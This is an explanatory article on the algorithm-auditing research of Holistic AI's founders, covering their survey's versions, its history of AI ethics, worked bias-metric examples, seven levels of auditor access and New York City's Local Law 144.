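# Research on algorithm auditing and AI ethics by the founders of Holistic AI

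## The authors, their papers and their overview of AI ethics

An algorithm audit checks whether an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. The auditor tests the system, reads the documents describing how it was built, and reports the faults. Companies and public bodies use algorithms to screen job applicants, score borrowers and guide medical treatment, and some of these systems have treated people unfairly or failed at great expense. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, who worked together at University College London (UCL), wrote a series of papers arguing that algorithms should be audited much as company accounts are. They also founded Holistic AI, which sells software for such audits.

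### From UCL to Holistic AI

The two founders trained in different subjects. Koshiyama took a PhD in computer science at UCL. According to Holistic AI's page *Adriano Koshiyama*, Koshiyama also did research at the AI Labs of the bank Goldman Sachs and spent part of the doctorate at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. Kazim studied chemistry and then philosophy, and has a doctorate in philosophy. According to Holistic AI's page *Emre Kazim*, Kazim's job in UCL's computer science department was to help develop an interdisciplinary response to AI ethics, and the two met through this work. They met in 2018, according to a profile also titled *Emre Kazim* by the International Curators Forum, an arts organisation. In an interview with Behrens (2022), *5 Q’s for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, Kazim also began the story in that department.

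Holistic AI's history, *Our Foundation*, attributes the company's founding to a lack of governance suited to the speed and complexity of AI. Both founders' profiles date the company to 2020. The founders' best-known paper, a survey of algorithm auditing, first appeared in February 2021, so they were already in the business when they predicted in it that a new industry of auditors would arise.

### What the papers mean by audit and assurance

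The papers take financial audit as their model. An outside accountant checks a company's accounts against accounting standards and signs an opinion on them, and investors who will never see the ledgers rely on that signature. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, the journal version of the survey, expect governments, businesses and society to require something similar for algorithms. They divide the work into four parts:

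- Development is the building and documenting of the system.
- Assessment is the evaluation of how it behaves and what it can do.
- Mitigation is the work of improving its results.
- Assurance is the declaration that it conforms to "predetermined standards, practices or regulations".

To assess a tool that ranks job applicants, an auditor might measure how often it recommends women and men. If the developers then change the training data to close a gap, that is mitigation. Assurance comes only when someone declares that the tool meets a named standard, such as a rule on how large the gap may be.

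Koshiyama and colleagues set out several steps towards that declaration. The technical tests are combined with a review of governance, including who is responsible for failures and how staff learn to oversee the system. An impact assessment before deployment covers wider effects. The auditor then identifies the standards that apply, whether general or specific to a sector such as finance, and keeps records that a certifier or an insurer can use. To find risks that nobody has listed in advance, the authors recommend red teaming, in which testers act as hostile outsiders and look for weaknesses. The final certificate might cover the whole system or only one risk, such as privacy. It might also go to a person, such as an engineer or a "responsible AI officer".

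The declaration covers only what the underlying standard covers. Koshiyama and colleagues acknowledge that a system can pass its audit and still break a law that the audit framework left out.

The comparison with accounting is weakest on standards, because accountants have detailed ones to check against. In *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, which applies the survey to hiring software, Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021) wrote that the standards for their sector were still unclear. When Leavy asked in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing* what auditing was for, Kazim answered that it was "to create a public standard" that could facilitate trust. So the audit has to check a system against a standard and also help create that standard. Until the standard exists, an algorithm audit is closer to an expert's review than to a signed set of accounts. It may still be worth having,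 but a buyer should not treat the two as equivalent.

A second difference is the auditor's role. Independence rules generally bar financial auditors from preparing the accounts they audit. Koshiyama and colleagues assume that an algorithm's auditor will recommend repairs, and perhaps insist on a particular one, before a further audit of the result. They do not say who the certifying authorities would be or whether they would be separate from the auditors. That separation matters because an auditor who chose the repair has a reason to find that it worked.

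### The sequence of papers

The first paper in the series is *Algorithms: Law and Regulation*, which Philip Treleaven, Jeremy Barnett and Koshiyama published in 2019 in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering body IEEE. The later survey cites it on whether the law should treat an algorithm as an artificial person, as it does a company. The argument is that algorithms now interact with people, companies and one another, and so need a legal status. By 2024 the authors had moved this question to their closing remarks, among the topics that the survey had not covered at length. Auditing can go ahead without an answer, because an audit can hold the developer or the user to account whatever the software's legal status.

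In 2020 Kazim and Koshiyama posted *AI Assurance Processes* on SSRN, a site for papers not yet published in a journal. They also wrote comments on proposals such as the European Commission's white paper on AI and the IEEE's guidelines on ethical design. In the survey, Koshiyama and colleagues credit the IEEE comment for a table that sorts risks by whether they are technical and whether they are known. The table lists bias as a known technical risk and the loss of human skills as an unknown non-technical risk.

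The survey exists in three versions. *Towards Algorithm Auditing* appeared as a preprint in 2021 with 20 authors. A short version with three authors, *Algorithm Auditing*, appeared in *Computer* in April 2022. *Royal Society Open Science* published the full survey in May 2024, with the original 20 authors and two more, Airlie Hilliard and Siddhant Chatterjee. The authors work for universities, the UK tax authority, the London Stock Exchange, Unilever and Holistic AI, among others, so they include people who build, buy and regulate algorithms.

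The scandals that open the abstract changed between the first version and the last. The 2021 preprint's abstract began with Volkswagen, whose emissions scandal cost it $34.69 billion in fines, followed by Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $450 million because of a software glitch, and Amazon's recruiting tool. The 2024 abstract keeps Amazon but replaces the other two with Google's photo software, which labelled a Black couple as gorillas in 2015, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter.

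The new examples fit the subject better. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat an emissions test, and Knight Capital's trouble was a fault in a trading system. Neither case involved a machine that had learned something its makers did not intend, which is the problem that most of the survey's methods address. But the 2024 examples leave out the financial cost of failure, which the 2021 examples included, even though the abstract still opens with companies' fear of "major financial or reputational damage". All three newer cases are about prejudice or offence, so they illustrate bias well but do little to show why an auditor should also test for the survey's other three risks, robustness, privacy and explainability.

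The definition of auditing also changed. Holistic AI's *AI Auditing*, a glossary entry dated 15 February 2021, takes its wording from the preprint, which defines auditing as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring" an algorithm's safety, legality and ethics. Kazim and colleagues used the same three verbs in their hiring paper that September, but in 2024 "monitoring" replaced "mitigating".

The 2024 text still lists mitigation as one of the four parts of the work and has a full section on how to do it. Repair therefore remains part of the auditor's job, although the new definition, read alone, suggests otherwise and seems closer to accounting. The new verb extends the work past launch, because monitoring continues while the system is in use. The data the system receives may then drift away from the data it was trained on, which a single inspection before launch would miss.

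### The overview of AI ethics and the three phases

The case for auditing also rests on an account of how AI ethics developed, for which the 2024 survey cites an earlier paper by the founders, *A high-level overview of AI ethics* (Kazim and Koshiyama, 2021). They posted it on SSRN in 2020 and published it in the journal *Patterns* in 2021. Its stated aim, which Holistic AI's page for the paper repeats, is to introduce basic concepts and sketch "approaches and central themes" in a conceptual discussion. The paper was meant to introduce the field, not to measure how it had changed.

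In the 2024 survey, Koshiyama and colleagues use "AI ethics" to mean the literature that grew out of public awareness of AI's social effects, and they treat "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" as other names for it. This usage defines the field by its subject and does not assume a particular moral theory. Kazim and colleagues describe auditing as drawing on ethics, law, software security and certification.

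The fullest telling of the history is in the hiring paper. Kazim and colleagues divide it into three phases:

1. **Principles.** Universities, governments, companies and campaign groups published lists of principles for the ethical use of AI.
2. **Processes.** Engineers tried to build ethics into systems from the start, an approach called ethics by design. They came to see that governance, social impact, legal compliance and engineering standards all belonged in the process of making a system.
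3. **Assurance and audit.** The current task is to standardise the use of AI, whether through law, industry best practice or rules for a single sector.

Koshiyama and colleagues give the same order in 2024 and describe the present phase as the need to "standardize and operationalize" AI ethics.

Telling the history this way strengthens the case for auditing. A list of principles requires developers to be fair without explaining how. Ethics by design gives them methods, but outsiders have only the developers' word that they used them. An audit provides a way to check. Readers who accept this sequence will tend to see auditing as the next stage of a maturing field, and will be less inclined to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for instance in better design or in a ban on some uses.

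The papers mostly assert this sequence without arguing for it. Kazim and colleagues introduce the third phase with "we believe", date none of the three phases, and give no count of publications or policies to show that one phase gave way to the next. The survey's citation adds little support because it is to the founders' own introduction to the field.

They do give one reason for preferring their framework, writing that the approaches of the first two phases fail to recognise that governance has both a technical side (accuracy, security, bias) and a non-technical side (responsibility, training, documentation). This is a fair criticism of principles, but as a criticism of the second phase it is hard to reconcile with their own description, a few paragraphs earlier, of people working on processes who had recognised that governance and law matter alongside engineering. Kazim and colleagues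 also compare their framework with other auditing proposals, and fault some of those for leaving out technical risks such as robustness. That comparison may show that their audit is more complete, but it cannot show that auditing is better than the alternatives.

Koshiyama and colleagues make a stronger argument elsewhere in the 2024 survey, though they do not connect it to the three phases. In the 1980s and 1990s the typical AI program was an expert system, which imitated a specialist's decisions from a store of knowledge. Checking its quality meant checking the model and how its developers had built it. Most industrial AI now learns from data, and they point out that the data are a new source of risk and interact with the model in complicated ways. If they are right, good intentions and a careful design process are not enough. Somebody also has to test the finished system, because a fault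 may show only in what it does. But this argument supports testing by anyone competent, so the case for an outside auditor needs the further premise that developers cannot be trusted to report on themselves.

The authors also predict that audits will become compulsory, and this prediction has proved more accurate than the history. In 2021 Kazim and colleagues could cite only a debate among New York City's lawmakers about bias audits for hiring tools. Three years later the survey cites the city's Local Law 144, which requires those audits, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of online platforms. The authors' posts for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, show the same change. The OECD's page *Emre Kazim* lists one from August 2021 that calls the work a "first step" towards defining an audit, and one from July 2024 that says audits "are becoming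 the norm". The two laws show that legislators in some places want audits, but not whether audits make algorithms fairer or safer.

### The review of the Information Commissioner's guidance

The founders' writing on the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is an example of the third phase. In February 2020 the ICO published draft guidance on how to audit AI systems that process personal data. Kazim and Koshiyama responded at a workshop that year with *A Review of the UK-ICO’s Draft Guidance on the AI Auditing Framework*. Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama (2021) expanded the review into a journal article, *AI auditing and impact assessment*.

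The ICO wanted developers to state a system's margin of error in an assessment at the earliest stage of a project. Kazim and Koshiyama objected that nobody can estimate the error before building a few models and trying them on data. They noted that the ICO offers several measures of bias in its guidance and then warns that these conflict, and they suggested that it rank them or recommend best practice. More broadly, they questioned whether rules written for data protection suit AI at all. The journal version uses facial recognition as an example. An auditor needs data on race to find out whether a system works equally well for people of different races, but a strict view of privacy would remove that data.

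The review supports the three-phase history in one respect, since a regulator was turning general principles into a method of audit. But it also suggests that the phases overlap. Kazim and Koshiyama praised the draft for having developers work out the relevant law at the start of a project, because this would move them towards a "legal/ethical-by-design approach". That is the method of the second phase, and in 2020 they were recommending it as part of an audit.

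## The survey's four risks: bias, robustness, privacy and explainability

In the survey's 2024 text, Koshiyama and colleagues name four kinds of risk for an audit to measure, which they call risk verticals: robustness, bias, explainability and privacy. They chose these four as the "most mature and impactful" from an engineering point of view. They give formulas for robustness and bias, but only lists of tests and techniques for privacy and explainability. Kazim and Koshiyama had asked the ICO in 2020 to rank its conflicting measures of bias, and the same difficulty arises in their own survey.

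The formulas compare a model's prediction with the correct answer. The model is f, the data it receives about a case is x, and the correct answer is y. In hiring, x might be an applicant's CV, y whether the applicant is suitable, and f(x) the model's prediction.

### Robustness

A robust system works on new cases and is hard to sabotage. Koshiyama and colleagues use four criteria for robustness: accuracy, resilience to attack, a fallback plan for failures, and reliability. They take these from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote, and pair each with a technical idea.

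Accuracy becomes expected loss. A loss function L puts a price on each mistake, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and expected loss is the average price:

expected loss = mean of L(y, f(x))

Strictly, the average covers every case the system might process. Nobody has data on all of them, so the auditor uses a validation set, which contains examples the developers kept out of training.

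Resilience to attack becomes adversarial risk. The auditor makes a small change δ to each input, chooses the change that does the most damage, and averages the results:

adversarial risk = mean of the largest L(y, f(x + δ)) over all permitted δ

Suppose a tool judges 90 of 100 CVs correctly, but a trivial rewording would reverse its judgement on 25 of those 90. Its expected loss is 0.10, and its adversarial risk is 0.35 because that measure counts the 25 as well as the 10 errors. Adversarial risk is much harder to measure, because an auditor can rarely try every small change. The auditor instead reports the worst change found, and a cleverer attacker may find a worse one. The result also depends on what counts as a small change. An auditor can cap the change to each pixel in a photograph, but there is no obvious cap for a CV.

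For fallback and safety, Koshiyama and colleagues use formal verification, which checks whether a system's outputs obey a fixed constraint, such as a law of physics. Their formula estimates the share of inputs near a typical one for which the constraint holds. Even if it holds for every input in a sample, this doesn't prove that it holds for all inputs. Some of the methods they list can determine whether it holds for every input in a range, while others only compute bounds, which may be inconclusive. They link reliability to continuous integration, the software practice of testing a program automatically after each change.

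The survey's remedies include training the model on adversarial examples and a "circuit-breaker" for a system in use. It also lists cross-validation and the detection of concept drift, which find faults more than they repair them. In cross-validation, developers repeatedly train the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. Concept drift is a change over time in how inputs relate to correct answers.

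### Bias

Koshiyama and colleagues trace most bias to the training data. The data may reflect prejudiced past decisions, include few examples from a minority group, or be less informative about that group. A system's predictions can also influence the data it is later trained on, as when police records reflect where earlier predictions sent the police. Deleting a protected attribute such as race does not solve the problem, because other attributes, such as neighbourhood, can be proxies for it.

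One way to define fairness is to require that similar individuals receive similar treatment. The survey's two formulas take the other approach and compare groups. Both come from AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, so the measures themselves are not new. With group B as the less favoured group, they are:

statistical parity difference = selection rate of B − selection rate of A

average odds difference = ½ × [(false positive rate of B − false positive rate of A) + (true positive rate of B − true positive rate of A)]

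The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants the tool accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it accepts. Each difference is group B's rate minus group A's, following Kazim and colleagues, who compare the unprivileged group with the privileged one in their hiring paper. A negative parity difference therefore means that group B does worse. They also use the impact ratio, B's selection rate divided by A's, but call it disparate impact.

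Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 are suitable in group A and 20 in group B. The tool accepts 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in both groups, so it accepts 40 + 10 = 50 people from group A and 16 + 16 = 32 from group B. The parity difference is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 and the impact ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. Both suggest bias against group B, but the average odds difference is 0, which suggests no bias.

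Whenever both groups face the same error rates, the parity difference equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in the share of suitable applicants. Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.18. The difference is zero only if the groups contain equal shares of suitable applicants or the tool selects suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate.

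Suppose the employer now insists on equal selection rates, and the tool accepts all 20 suitable applicants in group B and 30 of the 80 unsuitable ones. The parity difference falls to 0, but the average odds difference rises to 0.19, this time in group B's favour. The table compares these two versions of the tool with a third whose errors run in opposite directions.

| Version of the tool | Suitable accepted (A / B) | Unsuitable accepted (A / B) | Selection rate (A / B) | Parity difference | Impact ratio | Average odds difference | Overall accuracy |
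|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 32% | −0.18 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal selection rates | 80% / 100% | 20% / 37.5% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Opposite errors | 80% / 60% | 20% / 40% | 50% / 44% | −0.06 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.70 |

The version with opposite errors is the most worrying. Its true positive rate is 0.2 lower for group B and its false positive rate is 0.2 higher, so the two gaps cancel and the average odds difference is again 0. Yet the tool rejects eight of group B's 20 suitable applicants and accepts 32 unsuitable ones. The parity difference is also small, so an auditor who used only the survey's two formulas would probably pass the tool. The equal opportunity difference, a measure in the hiring paper, would reveal the fault because it compares only true positive rates. Here it is −0.2.

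Which measure to believe depends largely on how far one trusts the record of who was suitable. Kazim and colleagues note that in hiring this "correct answer" comes from another model or from a process such as manual screening, which may itself be biased. If, in the version with the same error rates, screeners had wrongly marked 30 suitable people in group B as unsuitable, the group would really contain 50 suitable applicants. The tool would have accepted 16 of the 20 whom the screeners recognised and about six of the 30 whom they missed, or 44% of the suitable people in group B, against 80% in group A. With corrected records, the average odds difference would be −0.18, the same as the parity difference. The parity difference can be calculated without these records, but it counts any gap in selection rates, even one that reflects a real difference in qualifications.

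Koshiyama and colleagues match each formula to a view of fairness. They link statistical parity to "equality of outcome", the view that groups with equal ability should have equal scores, but this match is imprecise because the formula does not include ability. The first version of the tool gives equally suitable people equal chances regardless of group, yet its parity difference is −0.18.

Neither formula allows for chance. If a tool accepted five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the gap could easily be due to chance, but that would be very unlikely with the same proportions in groups of a thousand. The hiring paper's "2-SD rule" allows for chance by treating a selection rate as unfair if it lies more than two standard deviations from the expected rate.

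In the survey, Koshiyama and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, and they leave the choice of definition to each organisation's governance, case by case. This is defensible, but a company allowed to choose its measure after seeing the results can often find one it passes. The founders had criticised roughly the same approach in the ICO's draft.

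The remedies act at three points:

- Before training, developers can give more weight to under-represented people or add examples of them.
- During training, they can impose a fairness constraint, or train a second model to guess each person's group from the predictions and penalise the first model when the guesses succeed.
- After training, they can adjust the decisions, for instance by resolving borderline cases in favour of the disadvantaged group.

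A fix that improves one measure can worsen another, as equalizing selection rates did in the example, so the company has to choose the measure before it chooses the fix.

### Privacy

Koshiyama and colleagues look for privacy risks in the data, in the algorithm, and in what the algorithm reveals about the data. Risks in the data are usually assessed through a data protection impact assessment, a review of how a project handles personal information and what harm could follow. The EU, the UK, Brazil and other jurisdictions have written it into law. The result is a qualitative judgement, such as the ICO's colour-coded rating.

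The main risk to the algorithm is model extraction, in which an outsider queries a system many times and uses the answers to build a copy. An auditor can attempt the same thing and see how closely the copy matches the original. Model extraction harms the company that owns the model, so it is closer to theft of a trade secret than to what most people mean by a privacy violation.

To test for membership inference, the auditor checks whether the system's answers reveal that a particular person's record was used in training. Models often respond more confidently to examples they were trained on, so high confidence can indicate that a record was in the training data. If that data came only from patients with a certain illness, anyone who learned that a person's record was included would also learn that the person had the illness. Related tests try to reconstruct the training data or infer facts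 about the group it came from.

Koshiyama and colleagues set no scale or pass mark for a membership test, though one could score it by how much its guesses beat chance. They do ask the auditor to state what the imagined attacker can see and whether the attack happens during or after training. Without those assumptions, a finding that a system "resisted attack" means very little.

Developers can reduce the privacy risk by collecting fewer variables, replacing names with codes or slightly altering the records. They can use federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without gathering the raw data in one place, or differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record changes the result much. Once the system is running, they can limit how many queries each user can send.

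### Explainability

Without an explanation, a rejected applicant cannot properly contest a tool's decision, and a developer cannot easily find the fault. Koshiyama and colleagues cite US credit scoring, where the law has long required explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, firms such as FICO list reasons for a score, generally four at most. Koshiyama and colleagues also read the EU's data protection regulation as giving people a right to know why an automated system made its decision. Kazim and colleagues were less sure about hiring, where they called the position "somewhat ambiguous".

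The survey sorts explanations by where they come from and how much they cover. Intrinsic explanations come from the model's own design, as with a short decision tree whose branches anyone can follow. Post-facto explanations come from a separate technique applied to a finished model, however opaque. Global explanations describe how the model behaves across a whole population, and local ones account for a single decision. Designers mostly want global explanations, while rejected applicants, judges and regulators tend to want local ones.

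Permutation importance, a global technique, measures how much accuracy falls when the auditor shuffles one variable, such as years of experience, among all the applicants. A large fall means the model relies on that variable. LIME, a local technique, fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as one more year of experience, so an applicant can learn from them what to do next.

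A post-facto explanation can be wrong. LIME describes a simple imitation of the model, and if the imitation is poor, the applicant receives a reason that had little to do with the decision. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore say auditors should test the accuracy and stability of explanations. They do not say how accurate an explanation must be, or measure whether the person who receives it understands it.

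Koshiyama and colleagues also define the two central terms, explainability and interpretability, inconsistently. They first define explainability as how well people can explain a model's internal mechanics, and interpretability as how well an observer can predict what the model will do. Their plain-language summary then uses interpretability to refer to the mechanics. An auditor would have to choose a definition before certifying a system as "explainable".

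### Trade-offs between the risks

Improving a system on one risk can make it worse on another. Koshiyama and colleagues write that in this field "hardly is there a solution, only trade-offs to be managed", and they illustrate the trade-offs with a series of charts.

One chart plots bias against accuracy, with a dot for each algorithm configuration. The authors set a limit of ±0.1 on the statistical parity difference and a minimum accuracy of 0.53. Only three configurations meet both conditions. The accuracy minimum is low, since random guessing would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers. The method is still useful because it requires a company to state how much bias it will accept and how much accuracy it will give up.

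But the result is only as reliable as the measures on the axes. Under these limits, the hiring tool that treated equally suitable people alike would fail, with a parity difference of −0.18. The version with opposite errors would pass, with a parity difference of −0.06 and an accuracy of 0.70, although it performs worse for group B and no better for group A. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that designers consult the business, end users, standards and regulations to find the limits. In hiring, the end user is usually the recruiter, so applicants may have no say.

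Another chart ranks 20 variables by their importance to a model. Dropping those below a cut-off of 0.025 leaves eight. The company then holds less personal data and has a simpler model to explain, though Koshiyama and colleagues warn that the simpler model may be easier to reverse-engineer. A single cut-off could also mislead, because a variable that seems unimportant on average may matter a great deal for a small group. In their mortgage example, the applicant's income and the size of the loan mattered considerably more to the model's decisions about women than about men, even though the model had not received the applicant's sex.

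They also plot each variable's effect on accuracy against its effect on the average odds difference. Variables that add much accuracy and little bias are worth keeping, and those that add almost no accuracy can be removed. The chart has the same weakness as the average odds difference, since a variable that pushes the two error gaps in opposite directions would seem harmless.

The authors are sceptical of the familiar claim that one must choose between an accurate model and an understandable one. They note that a simple linear model may be the most accurate, but only after its inputs have been processed so much that the model is no longer easy to follow.

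These charts are all illustrations. Koshiyama and colleagues do not identify a deployed system behind any of them, and the article comes with no data that a reader could use to repeat the analysis. The charts show what an auditor might draw, but not how often real systems face such choices or how steep the trade-offs are.

### How the list changed, and what was new in it

The list of risks varies between the founders' papers. In the hiring paper, Kazim and colleagues use "safety" instead of robustness and "transparency" instead of explainability. Transparency is broader because it also covers openness about governance, including documentation. In their July 2024 OECD essay, Koshiyama and colleagues list five risks for the same framework, adding efficacy, the risk that a system performs worse than its intended use requires, particularly on new data.

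In the survey, efficacy is part of robustness and is measured by expected loss. Separating them makes sense because a system can be stable but useless. A hiring tool, for example, might pick people no better than chance however its inputs are changed, and under a combined heading, its good result on stability could distract from its poor efficacy. But the change also means that two audits "against the framework" may have covered different things, which is awkward for authors who want audits to become standard.

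The survey took most of its list of risks from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Four of these correspond closely to the survey's risks: technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, and non-discrimination and fairness. Koshiyama and colleagues deal with the other three, human oversight, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment, under governance and impact assessment rather than in the technical tests. None of the four tests covers whether a tool should exist at all, and later critics have pressed this objection.

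The guidelines also came with an assessment list, which the expert group turned into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, so checking a system against the requirements was not new either. The survey added particular tests and repairs for each broad requirement, arranged by the stage of development at which they apply. For fairness, an auditor would check the balance of the population in the data at the start, measure bias after training, and monitor it once the system is in use. Some of these tests need more information than others. Average odds difference, for example, needs the true outcomes as well as the predictions. The individual techniques were already in the engineering literature, mostly in separate specialisms, and the survey brought them together for auditors.

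The survey also cites a February 2020 white paper in which the European Commission proposed rules for high-risk AI. These covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and remote biometric identification. The Commission doubted that an assessment before launch could verify compliance with the information requirement, which may be partly why explainability is harder to test than accuracy.

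Koshiyama and colleagues criticise the white paper for judging risk by sector. They argue that a simple chatbot for booking healthcare appointments could become too expensive to run merely because it is used in healthcare. This misreads the proposal, in which the Commission generally classed a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky, and said a hospital's appointment system would normally not meet that test. The exception was recruitment, which the Commission would treat as high-risk in any sector.

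## How much an auditor must see, and the case of hiring software

The tests for the four risks need different information, so Koshiyama and colleagues grade audits by how much of the system the auditor may see. The survey defines seven levels, ranging from a "black box", which outsiders can use but not open, to a "white box", which they can inspect in full. Engineers usually distinguish only these two extremes.

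### The seven levels of access

Each level from 2 upwards includes what is available at the levels below it. The parameters θ are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Level | What the auditor holds | A test that becomes possible | Typical application | Recommended oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Information about how the developers work, but no use of the model | Checklist | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
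| 2. Model access | The ability to run f on invented inputs | Adversarial attacks | Cybersecurity | External audit or certification |
| 3. Input access | The real inputs x, and so the predictions f(x) | Comparing selection rates between groups | Recruitment | External audit |
| 4. Outcome access | The true outcomes y | Comparing error rates between groups | Credit scoring | External audit |
| 5. Parameter control | The parameters θ, which the auditor can change | Checking whether results stay stable when θ changes | Facial recognition | External audit |
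| 6. Learning goal | The loss function L that guided training | Measuring how bias trades off against loss | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the type of model | Reviewing the choice of model | Self-driving vehicles | Internal audit |

For most middle levels, Koshiyama and colleagues expect software to run the tests through an interface, with little human work. A Level 7 audit would start with interviews about the system's goals. The auditor would then examine the system alongside the developers, report on it, and audit it again after the repairs. A Level 1 audit would start with the developers' self-assessment and end with a document that sets later checkpoints.

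The table is not a reliable list of minimum requirements. For example, it places model extraction at Level 6, but an outsider can attempt it with queries alone.

According to Koshiyama and colleagues, each step up in access makes the findings richer and more accurate but leaves less of the company's information secret. They rate secrecy from "very high" at Level 1 to "low" at Level 7, and the detail of the findings from "low" to "very high". The direction is hard to dispute, since an auditor who sees more can always ignore the extra. How much each step adds is less clear, because the ratings are only the researchers' judgement and nobody audited one system at several levels to compare the results. Levels 2 and 3 have the same ratings for both secrecy and detail, although Level 3 is where the company first hands over real people's data.

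The single scale for secrecy also covers both personal data and trade secrets. Koshiyama and colleagues say that an audit at Level 4 or below needs little or no sharing of intellectual property. A company therefore can't easily cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse Level 4 access, though it may have a good argument based on privacy.

Koshiyama and colleagues think Level 7, the top of the scale, suits internal auditors or in-house consultants, because an outsider would need agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. But their example for Level 7 is the self-driving vehicle, whose failures can kill people. If developers cannot be trusted to report on themselves, the company's own staff are a poor choice to audit such a system.

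### From audit to assurance

To report the results to buyers and regulators after the tests and repairs, Koshiyama and colleagues suggest a traffic-light dashboard that keeps updating while the system runs. In one version, green, amber and red stand for high, satisfactory and poor performance. In the version for audits, green means that the system complies and performs well, amber that it complies but performs poorly, and red that it does not comply. Because this version combines compliance and performance in one colour, a hiring tool that chose people no better than chance but broke no rule would be amber, while an excellent tool without a required document would be red.

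After an audit, a national regulator might certify the system in the way it licenses an organisation, or an industry body might set up its own scheme. Koshiyama and colleagues expect the company to provide evidence that it meets the standard, but do not say how much of the system the certifier must have seen. Two tools could therefore carry the same certificate even if one auditor read documents (Level 1) and another retrained the model (Level 6). Printing the auditor's level of access on the certificate would easily fix this.

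The last step is insurance. An insurer would price a policy by assessing each kind of risk, such as bias or robustness. In their OECD essay, Koshiyama and colleagues say that insurance could become a significant requirement in sectors such as healthcare, recruitment and housing. The company under audit usually pays the auditor, a weakness that insurance might help with. An insurer that relied on a lenient audit would have to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to want a strict one. But insurers need records of how often audited systems fail and what the failures cost, and neither the survey nor the essay contains any.

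### What the hiring paper adds

When Kazim and colleagues applied this scheme to recruitment in 2021, employers could already buy chatbots that interviewed applicants, games that estimated personality and software that analysed video interviews. The paper describes how to audit such products but does not report an audit of one. It lists four risks to a company that makes or buys them:

- **Compliance:** the tool may break labour, anti-discrimination or data protection law.
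- **Reputation:** the public may learn of unfair hiring, as happened to Amazon.
- **Finance:** the company may face fines and lawsuits, lose customers, or hire the wrong people.
- **Governance:** the company may lose control of a system that it cannot monitor or report on.

All of these are risks to the company. A wrongly rejected applicant matters here only if they sue, complain publicly or are someone the company would have wanted to hire. These risks give a company reasons to pay for an audit, but unfairness that nobody detects would harm the company very little.

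Kazim and colleagues then identify three parts of a system to audit. The first is the data. The auditor checks the inputs for protected characteristics and their proxies, compares the outputs between groups, and adds noise or removes variables to see whether the results hold. The second is the model. The auditor examines its type, parameters and objective, and looks for overfitting, meaning that the model has learned quirks of its training data and will do worse on new applicants. The third is development. The auditor asks why the developers used each variable, how they anonymised the data and when they checked for differences between groups.

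How strict the audit should be depends on four contextual factors. Kazim and colleagues consider a tool less risky the more control people have over it, and control is greatest when a person can intervene in every decision. They consider a simple filter early in recruitment less risky than a tool that chooses who attends the final interview. Reading emotions from facial expressions is more contentious and calls for stronger safeguards. The need to explain a rejection also varies. They think a rejected civil service applicant has a better claim to an explanation than one of thousands who applied for a graduate job.

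The point about early filters is doubtful. If a filter cuts 1,000 applicants to 100 and interviewers choose ten, the filter has made 900 of the 990 rejections. Kazim and colleagues describe CV screeners that reject applicants automatically, and by their first factor this lack of human control raises the risk. Their view of explanations has a similar problem, because a machine is most likely to have made the decision when a job has thousands of applicants.

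### Which level hiring needs

Kazim and colleagues recommend a high level of access for high-risk systems and give recruitment as an example. The survey's table, however, lists recruitment as the typical application for Level 3. The table is also hard to reconcile with another part of the survey, where Koshiyama and colleagues recommend white-box access for medium to high risks.

Perhaps "typical application" describes the access that vendors usually allow, while the hiring paper describes what they ought to allow, though neither paper says so. The hiring paper never gives a number for the level of access it recommends, and it treats "black-box" (Level 2 in the survey) and "process-access" (Level 1) as the same thing.

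The tests that Kazim and colleagues propose are a better guide to how much an auditor must see. Two of their bias measures, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference, use true outcomes and so require Level 4 access. Their review of the model's type and objective requires Level 7. An auditor with Level 3 access could not calculate these two measures or do the review, and would probably pass the earlier hiring tool with opposite errors, whose impact ratio was 0.88.

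But Level 4 is difficult to reach in hiring even when the company cooperates fully. Nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done the job, so the outcome y is missing for most of the people the audit is meant to protect. The auditor has to use substitutes such as screeners' verdicts, which more access to the model would not improve.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and its audit requirement took effect on 5 July 2023 after two postponements, according to Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations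 of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool with a ratio of 0.4 could satisfy it, though publishing that figure might lead to a discrimination claim.

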